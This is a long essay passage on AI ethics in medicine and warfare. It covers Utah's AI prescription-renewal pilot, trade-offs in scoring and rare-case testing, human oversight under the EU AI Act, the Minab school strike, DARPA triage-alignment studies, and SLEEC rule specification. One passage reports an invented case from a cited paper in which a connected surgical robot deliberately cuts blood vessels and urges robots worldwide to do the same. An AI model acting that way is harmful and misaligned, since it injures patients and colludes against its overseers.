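Utah is testing the same approach on a harder task. In January 2026 it began a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents this as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions. The AI can issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of medicines that a clinician has already prescribed.

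According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's account, physicians must check the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug. After that, the AI can prescribe on its own, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that after about three months the pilot was still in the first of three phases, in which a licensed practitioner authorises every request. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and where clinicians disagreed with the AI, Doctronic's analyses rated the risk "minor-to-moderate" at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

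Utah's licensing clinicians felt blindsided by the pilot (Medical Economics, *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?*, 2026), and by July the state's medical board wanted it halted (Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026). State and federal law don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements and the FDA has signalled it won't intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). The state's wider experiment has since grown to include pilots with three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems have signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

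Deseret News (2026) reported at the launch that Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* endorses the argument that agreement with doctors can't show that a system improves care, since the doctors may be wrong. For example, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that covering clinicians often approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review, so software could match their decisions closely even if it didn't check requests carefully.

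The pilot relies on written limits as well as test results. The AI may renew only about 190 drugs, and the list excludes controlled substances, injectables and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The memorandum proposes further rules for blood thinners, including questions about bleeding before each refill. If the patient answers "yes" to any of them, the request goes to a physician. These are mostly safety rules, but anyone can read them. The office also wants Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that disclaims liability for malpractice. Good test results wouldn't help an injured patient much if nobody were liable for the injury.

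### Where safety gives no answer

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins at length. They agree that a toaster needs only to be safe. But they describe three kinds of case in which safety isn't enough:

- A machine can allow harm by doing nothing. A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it won't pull them out either.
- A machine may have to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robotic triage nurse would.
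- Safety may conflict with something else that matters, as when a patient refuses medicine.

In such cases, they argue, some machines need to make moral judgements when handing the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

Formosa and Ryan also doubt that restricting the context will always work. Robbins has since suggested "enveloping" AI systems, much as a dishwasher encloses the dishes in a box. Driverless cars would get special zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan answer that people everywhere else would still face human drivers, who may be more dangerous. Even inside a zone, one car could break down in front of another.

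Their examples make it hard to argue that a care robot needs only to be safe, but they give less support to explicit constraints. Formosa and Ryan would count a neural network trained on ethical examples as potentially an explicit moral agent, and such a network might contain no rule that anyone could read. A supporter of tested performance could also accept all three kinds of case and propose testing for them. Engineers could stage 500 refusals, for example, and record what the robot does, but someone would then have to judge whether each response was right.

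### The moral choice inside a score

Even the eye-screening figures reflect a moral choice. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, and can run the software at two settings. The first has the sensitivity and specificity from the trial. The second is hypothetical and flags more people, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%.

| Setting | Missed cases | Needless referrals | Total errors |
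|---|---|---|---|
| As in the trial | 13 | 84 | 97 |
| More cautious | 5 | 180 | 185 |

The cautious setting catches eight more people with the disease and sends 96 more healthy people to a specialist, which is 12 needless referrals for each extra case. It is therefore better than the trial setting only if a missed case is more than 12 times as bad as a needless referral. The trial setting makes fewer errors in total, but counting errors treats a missed case, which may lead to loss of sight, as no worse than a wasted appointment. More data would make the numbers in the table more precise, but it wouldn't determine how much worse a missed case is than a needless referral.

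Utah's regulators faced a similar choice over whether to require the AI to see a patient's full medical record. Requiring it would catch some dangerous renewals, but it would also exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate in the memorandum. The office weighed the risk of bad renewals against the harm of missed medication, which it says is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, but let them decline both. This is a defensible judgement about whose risks matter most, which a trial could not have settled.

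The case for tested performance still stands, but the ethical choices are now made in the scoring rather than in the planner. If regulators publish the scoring weights, people can read them and object before the system goes into use, which is much of what supporters of explicit constraints want. But because a score is an average, a robot that wrongly overrides 3% of refusals may still pass by doing well on everything else, whereas a constraint that works protects each person who refuses.

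### Dilemmas too rare to test

Testing also needs enough cases. If a system handles *n* independent cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A clean run of 250 renewals in Utah would therefore not rule out a failure rate of up to about 1.2%. Checking 10% of later renewals would help find common mistakes but would be slow to reveal rare ones. An error that occurs once in 5,000 renewals would appear in the checked sample about once every 50,000 renewals.

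The eye trial was practical largely because the disease is common. Moral dilemmas can be much rarer. To show that a care robot mishandles fewer than 1% of some kind of dilemma, its makers would need about 300 examples without a failure. If the dilemma arises in one fall out of 1,000, they would have to observe about 300,000 falls. They could stage or simulate dilemmas instead, but only those that someone had thought of.

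In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu propose judging medical AI by its "implementation risk" rather than by whether people can interpret it. To account for missing evidence, they estimate this risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity and by the uncertainty about both. Uncertainty is one divided by confidence, so halving the confidence doubles the estimated risk. They would treat systems in the highest risk category as experimental and require closer human oversight, ethics approval and rigorous clinical evidence. They apply the method to Consent-GPT, a proposed chatbot that would take patients through the consent process before surgery, so it isn't limited to diagnosis.

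This method would rightly count an untested dilemma against the care robot. But the evidence needed to raise confidence might take decades to gather, and until then a person would have to supervise the robot closely in those situations.

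## The case for human judgement: keeping the decision or copying the decider

If trials can't show how a care robot will handle a rare dilemma, a person could handle it instead. The robot could phone the daughter of the woman on the kitchen floor and let the daughter decide whether to send an ambulance. Or the robot could decide itself, as the daughter would have. Both arrangements leave moral authority with a person, and neither obviously needs a written ethical principle in the planner.

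### Keeping the decision

The usual argument for leaving every morally weighty choice to the operator starts from responsibility. A clinician who has to answer for a choice can do so best if she made it herself. She can also notice things that nobody gave the machine as data, such as fear in a patient's voice, and the patient can argue with her before she acts.

*The Bot is Up! The Precautionary Principle and the HOT-Bot Framework* (Jones and Bramstedt, 2026) applies this to surgery. Jones is a paediatric surgeon and a paid member of the ethics advisory group at the drug company Roche, where Bramstedt heads bioethics. They want a surgeon to be able to stop or override the robot at every moment and to stay accountable for the operation. They present this as a precaution "for now" and support it with two invented cases. In one, a highly autonomous robot completes its planned operation but misses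 a treatable tumour beside the target while no surgeon is watching. Six months later the tumour is much larger. In the other, an internet-connected robot deliberately cuts major blood vessels during a hernia repair and encourages robots around the world to do the same, putting more than 50,000 patients at risk.

The missed tumour is the more realistic case, but it supports the requirement only if surgeons watching the robot would miss fewer tumours than it does, which is a question for trials. In the hernia case, a surgeon at the table might not react before the robot made the cut, though she could limit the damage. Besides oversight, Jones and Bramstedt want developers to train "a semblance of a moral compass" into the robots and give them a way to signal uncertainty to the surgeon. Such signals are practical because the surgeon would have to step in only for hard cases. But they work only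 if the robot can recognise a hard case, and the robot that missed the tumour would have signalled no uncertainty because it had detected nothing unusual.

### The oversight duty in European law

The European Union has written human oversight into its AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording. Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

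- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

None of this applies yet. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or law enforcement, were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers is now 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, these products include medical devices.

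The amendment also leaves gaps after those dates. The Commission may limit the oversight duty for certain products if existing safety law protects people at least as well. A model already on the market at its deadline can stay on sale without meeting the duty, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a new robot in 2029 that wasn't designed to meet Article 14. Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. Those requirements would probably cover a home-care robot that counts as a machine rather than a medical device.

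Article 14 is weaker than the view that a person should make every morally weighty choice. It requires that someone be able to intervene, in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy, but not that anyone approve each action. A care robot that called ambulances on its own might comply if the daughter could cancel the call. The article also contains no standard for deciding whether she should cancel it.

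The AI Act also deals only thinly with automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that the duty falls mainly on the companies that provide the systems, and argues that the Act doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. This seems right, because a nurse who knows all about automation bias will still approve requests too quickly if she gets forty of them a night.

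### When a clinician may overrule an AI

The power to override an AI system is of little use to a clinician who doesn't know when to use it. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) examines this problem through an invented case. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department short of breath, and a scan shows a small blood clot in the lung. Clots of this general kind can kill up to 30% of patients if untreated, but very small ones may not need treatment, and this patient has a history of bleeding and chronic kidney disease. A well-tested AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The experienced Dr Parker would rather give no drugs and monitor the patient closely, and clinical guidelines don't settle which option is better.

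Some philosophers think Dr Parker should defer. Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor who faces a system with superior knowledge ought, as far as the evidence goes, to bring her verdict into line with it, although they worry that this would damage patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens make a milder argument about diagnosis: if doctor and algorithm are about equally confident, deferring looks reasonable, because the algorithm has probably learned from several experts. Pozzi and colleagues reply that the two sides know different things. The system can compare the patient with thousands of others, while Dr Parker has heard that the patient had bad experiences with blood thinners and is afraid of bleeding. (The case is slightly rigged, because they have the system compare this patient with people who are healthy overall. Dr Parker could overrule it for that reason alone.)

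Official guidance mostly favours human judgement. The American Medical Association wants a person to be able to override the AI in nearly all medical decisions, and the World Health Organization wants clinicians to have the same power. The Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, reserves the final decision for a human whenever it affects someone's life or quality of life, "where time and circumstance permit". Pozzi and colleagues object that such rules don't specify when overruling is justified, so a doctor who simply dislikes algorithms can reject good advice. Their example of a harmful override comes from Alton Towers, an English theme park, where staff overrode a rollercoaster's computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. Pozzi and colleagues admit that comparable medical cases are hardly documented, so it is unclear how often wrongful overrides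 hurt patients.

Kempt and Nagel propose calling in another doctor whenever a physician and an AI disagree. The two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which neither can do with a machine. But treatment for a clot in the lung has to start promptly, and the new doctor may recommend something different from both.

Pozzi and colleagues would rather treat the disagreement as a reason to think again. Dr Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners, a compromise between her plan and the system's. This is sensible advice, though being a compromise doesn't make a treatment right.

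It is also advice for systems that recommend and then wait. If an autonomous system has already given the drug, Dr Parker has nothing to deliberate about. To keep the decision with her, the designers have to specify which actions the system must stop before. "Do not start blood thinners against the patient's wishes until a doctor confirms" is an explicit ethical constraint. Reserving moral choices for humans therefore seems to need at least one such constraint, specifying which choices the machine must hand over. Designers could instead train the system to hand over the right cases, but then the operator would have to trust that training.

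### Too little time and too little scrutiny

Time is the most obvious difficulty. Kochetkova's driverless car can't consult anyone before it crashes. The care robot has longer, but the daughter may be asleep when it phones. If she doesn't answer, even waiting is a choice, so somebody must have decided beforehand whether the robot calls the ambulance after five minutes, after an hour or not at all. The more often operators are out of reach, the more ethical decisions depend on defaults like this one.

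A human decision can also become a formality. The clinicians in Utah who approve refill requests from a queue with little individual review are a mild example. A much worse one is from the opening day of the US-Israeli war on Iran in February 2026, when two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that helps staff analyse intelligence and select targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with its help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of at least one every 86 seconds, although many people were working at once.

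There are two accounts of Maven's part in the strike. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. The officials blamed over-reliance on Maven, bad intelligence and outdated satellite images. The school had once been part of a military compound, and US databases still listed it as one. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records, and staff condensed hours of work on target lists into minutes. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had earlier cited sources who blamed people. The retired US general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus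 Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

The two accounts differ over the software, but Maven didn't launch the missiles by itself in either. If Petraeus is right, the strike had the human approval that supporters of human judgement ask for, but it didn't help. Staffing was part of the reason. Torpey reports that the regional command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no such team reviewed the site before launch.

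Minab is also a difficult case for supporters of explicit constraints. A written ban on striking schools would not have protected the school there, because the targeting database did not identify it as a school. A rule about evidence might have, such as a ban on approving any target without recent images of it. Palantir has since added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies.

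### A machine that decides as the medic would

A machine that copies its operator's priorities can act without waiting for her to decide, because she has in effect decided in advance by showing how she makes such choices. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has tested this idea in a programme called In the Moment, mainly on triage, the sorting of casualties when there are more than medics can treat at once.

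DARPA's In the Moment programme aims to describe how different people make high-stakes decisions, recreate some of the pressure in virtual reality, build algorithms that can match a person or a group, and develop a theory that predicts when people will delegate. Turek (2024) explains in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* that the programme defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm, which is closer to reliance than to trust in the ordinary sense. Engineers usually try to earn trust with low error rates, whereas In the Moment looks at human characteristics such as risk tolerance and values. Turek, who works at DARPA, hopes that a score for how closely a system matches a person could be a way to establish "appropriate trust".

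*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested whether a language model could take on a given set of priorities. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios in which each choice showed a high or low level of some attribute, such as fairness, risk aversion or sticking to protocol. The researchers instructed the model to choose as a person high or low in that attribute would. For each scenario they drew five answers under the "high" instruction and five under the "low" one. Each answer under the target instruction counted as a vote for the choice it picked, and each answer under the opposite instruction counted as a vote against the choice it picked. The best model, a version of Llama 2, made the matching choice about 83% of the time for high targets and 86% for low ones, compared with about 50% for both without instructions.

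The later systems work differently. The research company Kitware built some of them, and its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes how they choose. The language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute and writes out its reasoning. A simple formula, rather than the model, then selects the option closest to the person's profile.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a medic scores 0.8 out of 1 for favouring her own unit, and that a comrade and a stranger have comparable injuries. The model rates treating the comrade first at 0.9 on this attribute and treating the stranger first at 0.2. The system picks the comrade because 0.9 is closer to her score. For a medic who scores 0.3, 0.2 is closer, so the system picks the stranger. The formula measures how closely a choice matches the medic's score, not whether the medic is right.

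### What the medics chose

The main results come from McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They measured four attributes:

- merit focus, or how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation;
- affiliation focus, or how far someone ranks patients by how closely they belong to the medic's own unit;
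- personal safety, or how far someone puts their own safety first when there is danger;
- search or stay, or how far someone would look for more casualties rather than go on treating the current ones.

The team recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and reports results for 64 military medical participants. Each participant answered test scenarios that measured the attributes. The researchers then picked the profiles most and least like that participant's, and presented decisions from a system aligned to the similar profile, a misaligned system and a baseline without alignment. Participants rated how much they trusted each decision-maker and, when they had to choose between two, which one they would delegate to.

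Aligned systems came significantly closer to their targets than the baseline did on all four attributes, and also when they had to match real participants on all four at once. The test scores also predicted how people behaved in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including whom they treated first and whom they evacuated, so the scores seem to measure more than how people fill in questionnaires.

Alignment also predicted trust, with a correlation of .22 for single attributes and .23 for several together. These correlations are statistically significant but small. Squaring them shows that alignment accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in trust ratings. The rest may come from how trusting each medic is in general or from details of the scenarios.

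When participants had to choose, however, they picked the aligned system over the baseline 85% of the time. According to Kitware, this was the programme's goal for its second phase, up from 60%. Such a strong preference is compatible with the weak correlation. Suppose a wary medic gives the aligned system a trust rating of 2 and the baseline 1, while an easygoing medic gives them 5 and 4. Both prefer the aligned system, but alignment accounts for only a tenth of the variation in their ratings, and the rest comes from the difference between the two medics.

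The 85% comes from a forced choice with no option to keep the decision, so it doesn't measure how many medics would rather have delegated to neither system. The only alternative was a language model without alignment. A stricter comparison would be with a system that follows a good triage protocol, or with a trusted colleague.

Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes trials that the UK's defence laboratory ran in October 2025, at Colchester and Brize Norton, using DARPA's methods. The attributes included merit, affiliation, and patients' expected quality and length of life. Participants worked through desktop and virtual-reality scenarios, reviewed the decisions of a lead medic whose priorities either matched theirs or didn't, and said whether they would delegate to that medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. The announcement, published in March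 2026, gives no results.

Concealing the AI prevents people's general feelings about machines from affecting their answers, but it also makes the trial weaker evidence about reliance on machines. Someone who delegates to a fellow medic assumes that the medic is trained, can see when a case is unusual and will answer for mistakes. Participants may have assumed the same of the AI because they thought it was a person.

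### The medic's priorities and the patient's need

The American results are decent evidence that medics would rather delegate to a system that resembles them, but not that such a system would act ethically. If a stranger is bleeding faster than a medic's friend, triage by medical need puts the stranger first. A system that copies the medic's strong preference for her own unit may put the friend first. Going by the programme's own findings, she would probably trust that system more than one that went strictly by need, because it resembles her more.

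The programme's early work contains the same objection. Hu and colleagues define fairness as treating people alike whatever their group, and give favouring one's own group as an example of unfairness. By that definition, a system that faithfully copies a high affiliation focus is unfair. Copying could also spread the unfairness. Dstl hopes that one experienced medic's principles could guide other practitioners, so that they can treat larger groups faster. Any bias in those principles would then affect all of the other practitioners' patients.

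DARPA would probably reply that it studies cases with no agreed answer. It describes its subject as domains where experts disagree, and Dstl asks about affiliation on the assumption that all the injuries are comparable. If two casualties need treatment equally, medical need can't determine who goes first, and the medic's preference only breaks the tie. This is a fair defence of the experiments, because medics do face such ties and have to start with someone.

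The reply is a weaker defence of putting the systems to use. Experts who disagree about whom to treat first may still agree that some reasons are bad. They could think it permissible to start with either soldier but wrong to decide by unit badge, in which case tossing a coin would be better than copying the medic. The reply also assumes that the preference operates only in ties. The distance formula alone does not guarantee this, since a strong enough preference could outweigh a real difference in need. Designers could reasonably add a rule that the system must rank patients by need first and use the medic's priorities only to choose between patients with equal need, but that rule would be an explicit ethical constraint on the copied priorities.

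Copying in this form does share one feature with written constraints, because the profile is a set of numbers that people can read. An army medical service that saw "affiliation focus: 0.8" in a system's settings could object before anyone used the system. The service would find the same preference much harder to spot in a human medic.

The argument for copying is strongest when the machine copies the priorities of the person who lives with the result. McVay and colleagues suggest a use like this, in which a system would help represent a patient's own priorities in treatment decisions. In triage, however, the medic delegates and the casualties bear the consequences. The kitchen robot raises the same problem if the daughter set it up. She would always send an ambulance, so a robot that copies her will override her mother's refusal every time, and the daughter will be content to rely on it.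 A robot that copied the mother would leave her on the floor as she asked. We cannot tell from either woman's profile which of them the robot should copy.

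## Whether moral expectations can be written as rules

Before the woman falls, someone has to decide how the robot should treat her refusal, and to write a constraint they have to state that decision in terms a planner can use. "Respect her autonomy" won't work as a constraint because the robot has no sensor for autonomy. Researchers in York, Toronto and elsewhere have spent several years on a method for turning such principles into SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. A SLEEC rule has the form "when X then do Y unless Z", and the "unless" part is called its defeater.

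### From a principle to a rule

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, demonstrate the method on a robot that would help someone get dressed at home. It works roughly as follows:

1. The team lists what the robot can sense and do. This one can recognise speech, estimate the user's posture, open and close the curtains, and call a support team. A rule about facial expressions would be useless to a robot that can't read faces.
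2. The team chooses the relevant principles. Townsend and colleagues start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven basic duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and add others from law, professional codes and custom. They don't rank the principles in advance.
3. For each principle the team finds a proxy, which is something the robot can observe or do. Assent stands in for autonomy, and control of the curtains for privacy.
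4. Wherever a capability affects a proxy, the team writes a simple rule, such as opening the curtains when the user asks.
5. The team asks users, carers, lawyers and others when the simple rule would go wrong, and adds defeaters to deal with their answers. A defeater can cause new problems, so the team then checks the longer rule again.

The third step probably loses the most. A frightened person may assent to whatever the robot proposes, and a person with a head injury may refuse help that she would normally want. Townsend and colleagues accept such losses and expect a set of privacy rules to express some key features of privacy and leave others out. A robot could therefore follow every rule about assent and still fail to respect the person. But the proxy commits the designers to something specific, so the woman's daughter can object that her mother's "no" at three in the morning isn't worth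 much.

### What "unless" means

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, define the rule language precisely enough for software to check it. A rule begins with an event, such as a fall. It may add conditions on "measures", which are facts the robot can look up at any time, such as whether the user assents. A response then requires or forbids an action, often within a time limit. An "otherwise" clause can give a fallback if the robot misses a deadline. Lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists helped design the language. They strongly preferred "unless" to alternatives such as the "if-then-else" used in programming, mainly because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

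"Unless" is easy to misread, though. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, give the example of Ana, who attends a meeting unless she is in Rome. She won't necessarily miss the meeting if she is in Rome, since she might join remotely. Similarly, "call for help after a fall unless she refuses" removes the robot's duty to call but still allows it to call. To protect the refusal, the rule has to add "in which case do not call".

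The order of the defeaters matters too. Townsend and colleagues end up with a rule that amounts to this:

> When the user asks, open the curtains, unless she is undressed, in which case keep them closed and explain why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case open them.

If the user is both undressed and highly distressed, both exceptions apply. In Getir Yaman and colleagues' language, the last exception whose condition is true takes precedence, so the robot opens the curtains. If the order were reversed, it would keep them closed. Townsend and colleagues chose this order because they judged that refusing a highly distressed person would do more harm than the loss of privacy. A reader who doesn't know the convention could easily miss that the order of the two clauses reflects a moral decision.

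There is also more than one convention. Troquard and colleagues treat the exceptions as nested, so that the second one counts only if the first one applies. For the published rule, both readings give the same result in every case, but they come apart if someone reverses the exceptions:

| User's state | Published order, either reading | Reversed order, last true exception wins | Reversed order, nested exceptions |
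|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed, calm | Open | Open | Open |
| Dressed, distressed | Open | Open | Open |
| Undressed, calm | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Undressed, distressed | Open | Closed | Closed |

In the last column, the robot exposes an undressed person who is calm but refuses one who is upset, which is the opposite of what Townsend and colleagues intended.

The same ambiguity could hurt someone in a rule for the rehabilitation robot in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. After a minute's rest, the robot shows the patient the next exercise, with three exceptions in this order: if the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages them; if it has already encouraged them, it asks how they want to proceed; and if the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. The paper gives priority to the last true exception,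 so the robot would alert the nurse whenever the patient is hurt. But the paper also says the robot checks for physical problems only after encouraging the patient. Under this nested reading, a patient who finishes every repetition and then reports a sore knee is shown the next exercise.

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, avoid the problem by rewriting the curtains rule without "unless". If the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains; otherwise, if she isn't highly distressed, it keeps them closed; otherwise it opens them. This is safer for programmers, but the lawyers and ethicists liked this style less. Designers could keep "unless" and print a table like the one above beside each rule to show everyone what the rule does in each case.

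### A fall and a fire

Calinescu and colleagues work through the method for the ALMI home-care robot. Its first set of rules included these two:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless they don't assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Each rule seems sensible by itself. But suppose the woman falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1. The fire rule requires a call by minute 3, and the fall rule forbids one until minute 4, so the robot can't obey both. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to 1 minute. It then ends as the alarm sounds, and the robot has two minutes left in which to call. (Their text gives the original ban as three minutes, but their table of rules has four. The rules can clash either way, though with a three-minute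 ban the alarm would have to sound within the first minute.)

The drawback of this repair is that the robot now respects a refusal for one minute instead of four even when there is no fire, as in most falls. Giving the fire rule priority would have kept the four-minute pause. Software can detect the conflict between the rules, but whether to shorten the pause for everyone or rank one rule above the other is a moral choice.

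The shorter ban can also conflict with the fire rule if the fire comes first. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0 and the robot hasn't called by minute 1.5, when the woman falls and refuses help. The ban then runs until minute 2.5, but the fire rule's deadline is minute 2. A robot that calls as soon as it detects smoke will avoid this conflict, but the rules allow it to wait.

The fall rule's other fault, described earlier, is that it never requires a call for an unconscious person, who can't assent. The revised rule adds a measure of whether the person is responsive:

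| Person on the floor | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Assents | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Responds but doesn't assent | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Doesn't respond | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

The new measure requires the robot to have a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and using a trained perception system to detect an answer. Someone then has to decide, without help from the written rule, whether a groan counts as an answer.

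The middle row covers the woman on the kitchen floor. Once her minute is up, the rule neither requires nor forbids a call, so the planner decides what to do for the rest of the night. The rule also has no measure of competence, so it treats a clear-headed refusal the same as a confused one, although most people would want to know which it was before leaving her there.

Calinescu and colleagues later describe the guardrail that would enforce the revised rule on the working robot as blocking the call unless the person assents or something more urgent, such as a smoke alarm, takes priority. This description omits the rule's test of responsiveness and its one-minute limit. A programmer who followed it literally would build a robot that never called for an unconscious person unless something more urgent also happened. The description is probably a loose summary, because the same passage refers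 to the revised rule by name. But it shows how easily a correction to a rule can be left out of the program, which is why they also want engineers to check the robot's design against its rules.

### Four faults that software can find

A set of rules can go wrong in four ways that software can detect:

- **Conflict:** the robot can reach a situation in which it can't obey all its rules.
- **Redundancy:** a rule adds nothing to what the other rules already require.
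- **Insufficiency:** the robot could obey every rule and still do something that the people consulted want to prevent.
- **Over-restriction:** the rules prevent the robot from doing something it is there to do.

Researchers use two methods to look for these faults. Getir Yaman and colleagues translate each rule into a formal description of the events it allows and the time between them. Software then runs two rules side by side. The rules conflict if they reach a point where nothing more can happen, or where time can pass but no event can occur. The software lists the events that led to that point.

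One of their examples is a firefighting drone that must fly home within a minute if its battery is critical and the air is cooler than 25°C, but must not fly home for five minutes after sounding its alarm. The software found that if the alarm sounds 13 seconds after the battery becomes critical, the drone reaches its one-minute deadline 47 seconds later, while it is still forbidden to fly home. A person reading the two rules might not think of combining them. This method is good at finding timing problems, and it also reveals the clash between the fall and fire rules, but it finds only conflicts and redundancies between pairs of rules.

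Some conflicts involve three rules. Suppose one rule requires a care robot to message the daughter within five minutes of a fall or, failing that, a neighbour within another five. A second rule forbids messages to the daughter for half an hour after a fall, and a third forbids messages to the neighbour for the same period. The robot can obey any two of these rules but not all three, so checking the rules in pairs would miss the conflict.

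Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, therefore check all the rules together, by translating them into logic and testing whether any possible sequence of events satisfies them all. Their method can find all four faults, but for the last two, the people consulted must also write down what the robot must never do and what it must remain able to do. The method exposed the fault concerning unconscious people because someone had stated that the robot must be able to call for help.

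Feng and colleagues report nine case studies, on machines ranging from care robots to drones that detect tree disease. Ethicists, lawyers, psychologists, engineers and others wrote 233 rules, and the analysis found 62 problems, about one for every four rules. This is good evidence that competent people write faulty rules and that software can help them. The number of remaining faults is unknown, because the software can detect that rules are insufficient only if somebody has written down the relevant concern.

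Consent causes conflicts of its own because people can change it while a machine is working. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies the whole-set check to a system that monitors a patient's vital signs. If the patient restricts consent while the system is tracking them outdoors, one rule requires the tracking to stop and another requires it to continue, so the controller cannot follow both. A rule-writer who assumes that patients give consent only once, at the start, would miss this conflict.

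Rule writers also have to understand a fault before they can choose a repair, and a logical proof or a list of clock ticks is hard for a lawyer or carer to read. The tool in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) turns the proof into a diagnosis that highlights the rules responsible. Its developers tried it with eight people in a preliminary study. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to explain the pairwise checker's results in plain language. These explanations should help, but a fluent, mistaken one could lead people to repair the wrong rule, so they should rerun the check after every change.

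Such checks probably don't take long enough to be a serious obstacle. Troquard and colleagues prove that working out what a set of SLEEC rules requires is coNP-complete, so in the worst case the time needed may grow exponentially with the size of the set. But Getir Yaman and colleagues expect a typical robot to need tens of rules rather than hundreds, and few of them to have long lists of exceptions.

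### How distressed is "highly distressed"?

None of these checks can verify that a word in a rule means what people think it means. The curtains rule treats "undressed" and "highly distressed" as facts that the robot can look up, but someone has to define them first. Assadi and Inverardi define them using fuzzy logic, which gives a statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1.

For clothing, the user scores how far each kind of garment makes her dressed. In their example a top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a nightgown 0.8, a dress 1, and socks or a hat 0.1. She counts as dressed if the total reaches 0.8. A top and trousers come to 0.9, which is enough, while a hat and a sock are nowhere near. A second pair of socks adds nothing, as common sense suggests. (The printed algorithm counts equal scores only once, however. A user who gave tops and trousers 0.5 each would therefore count as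 undressed while wearing both.)

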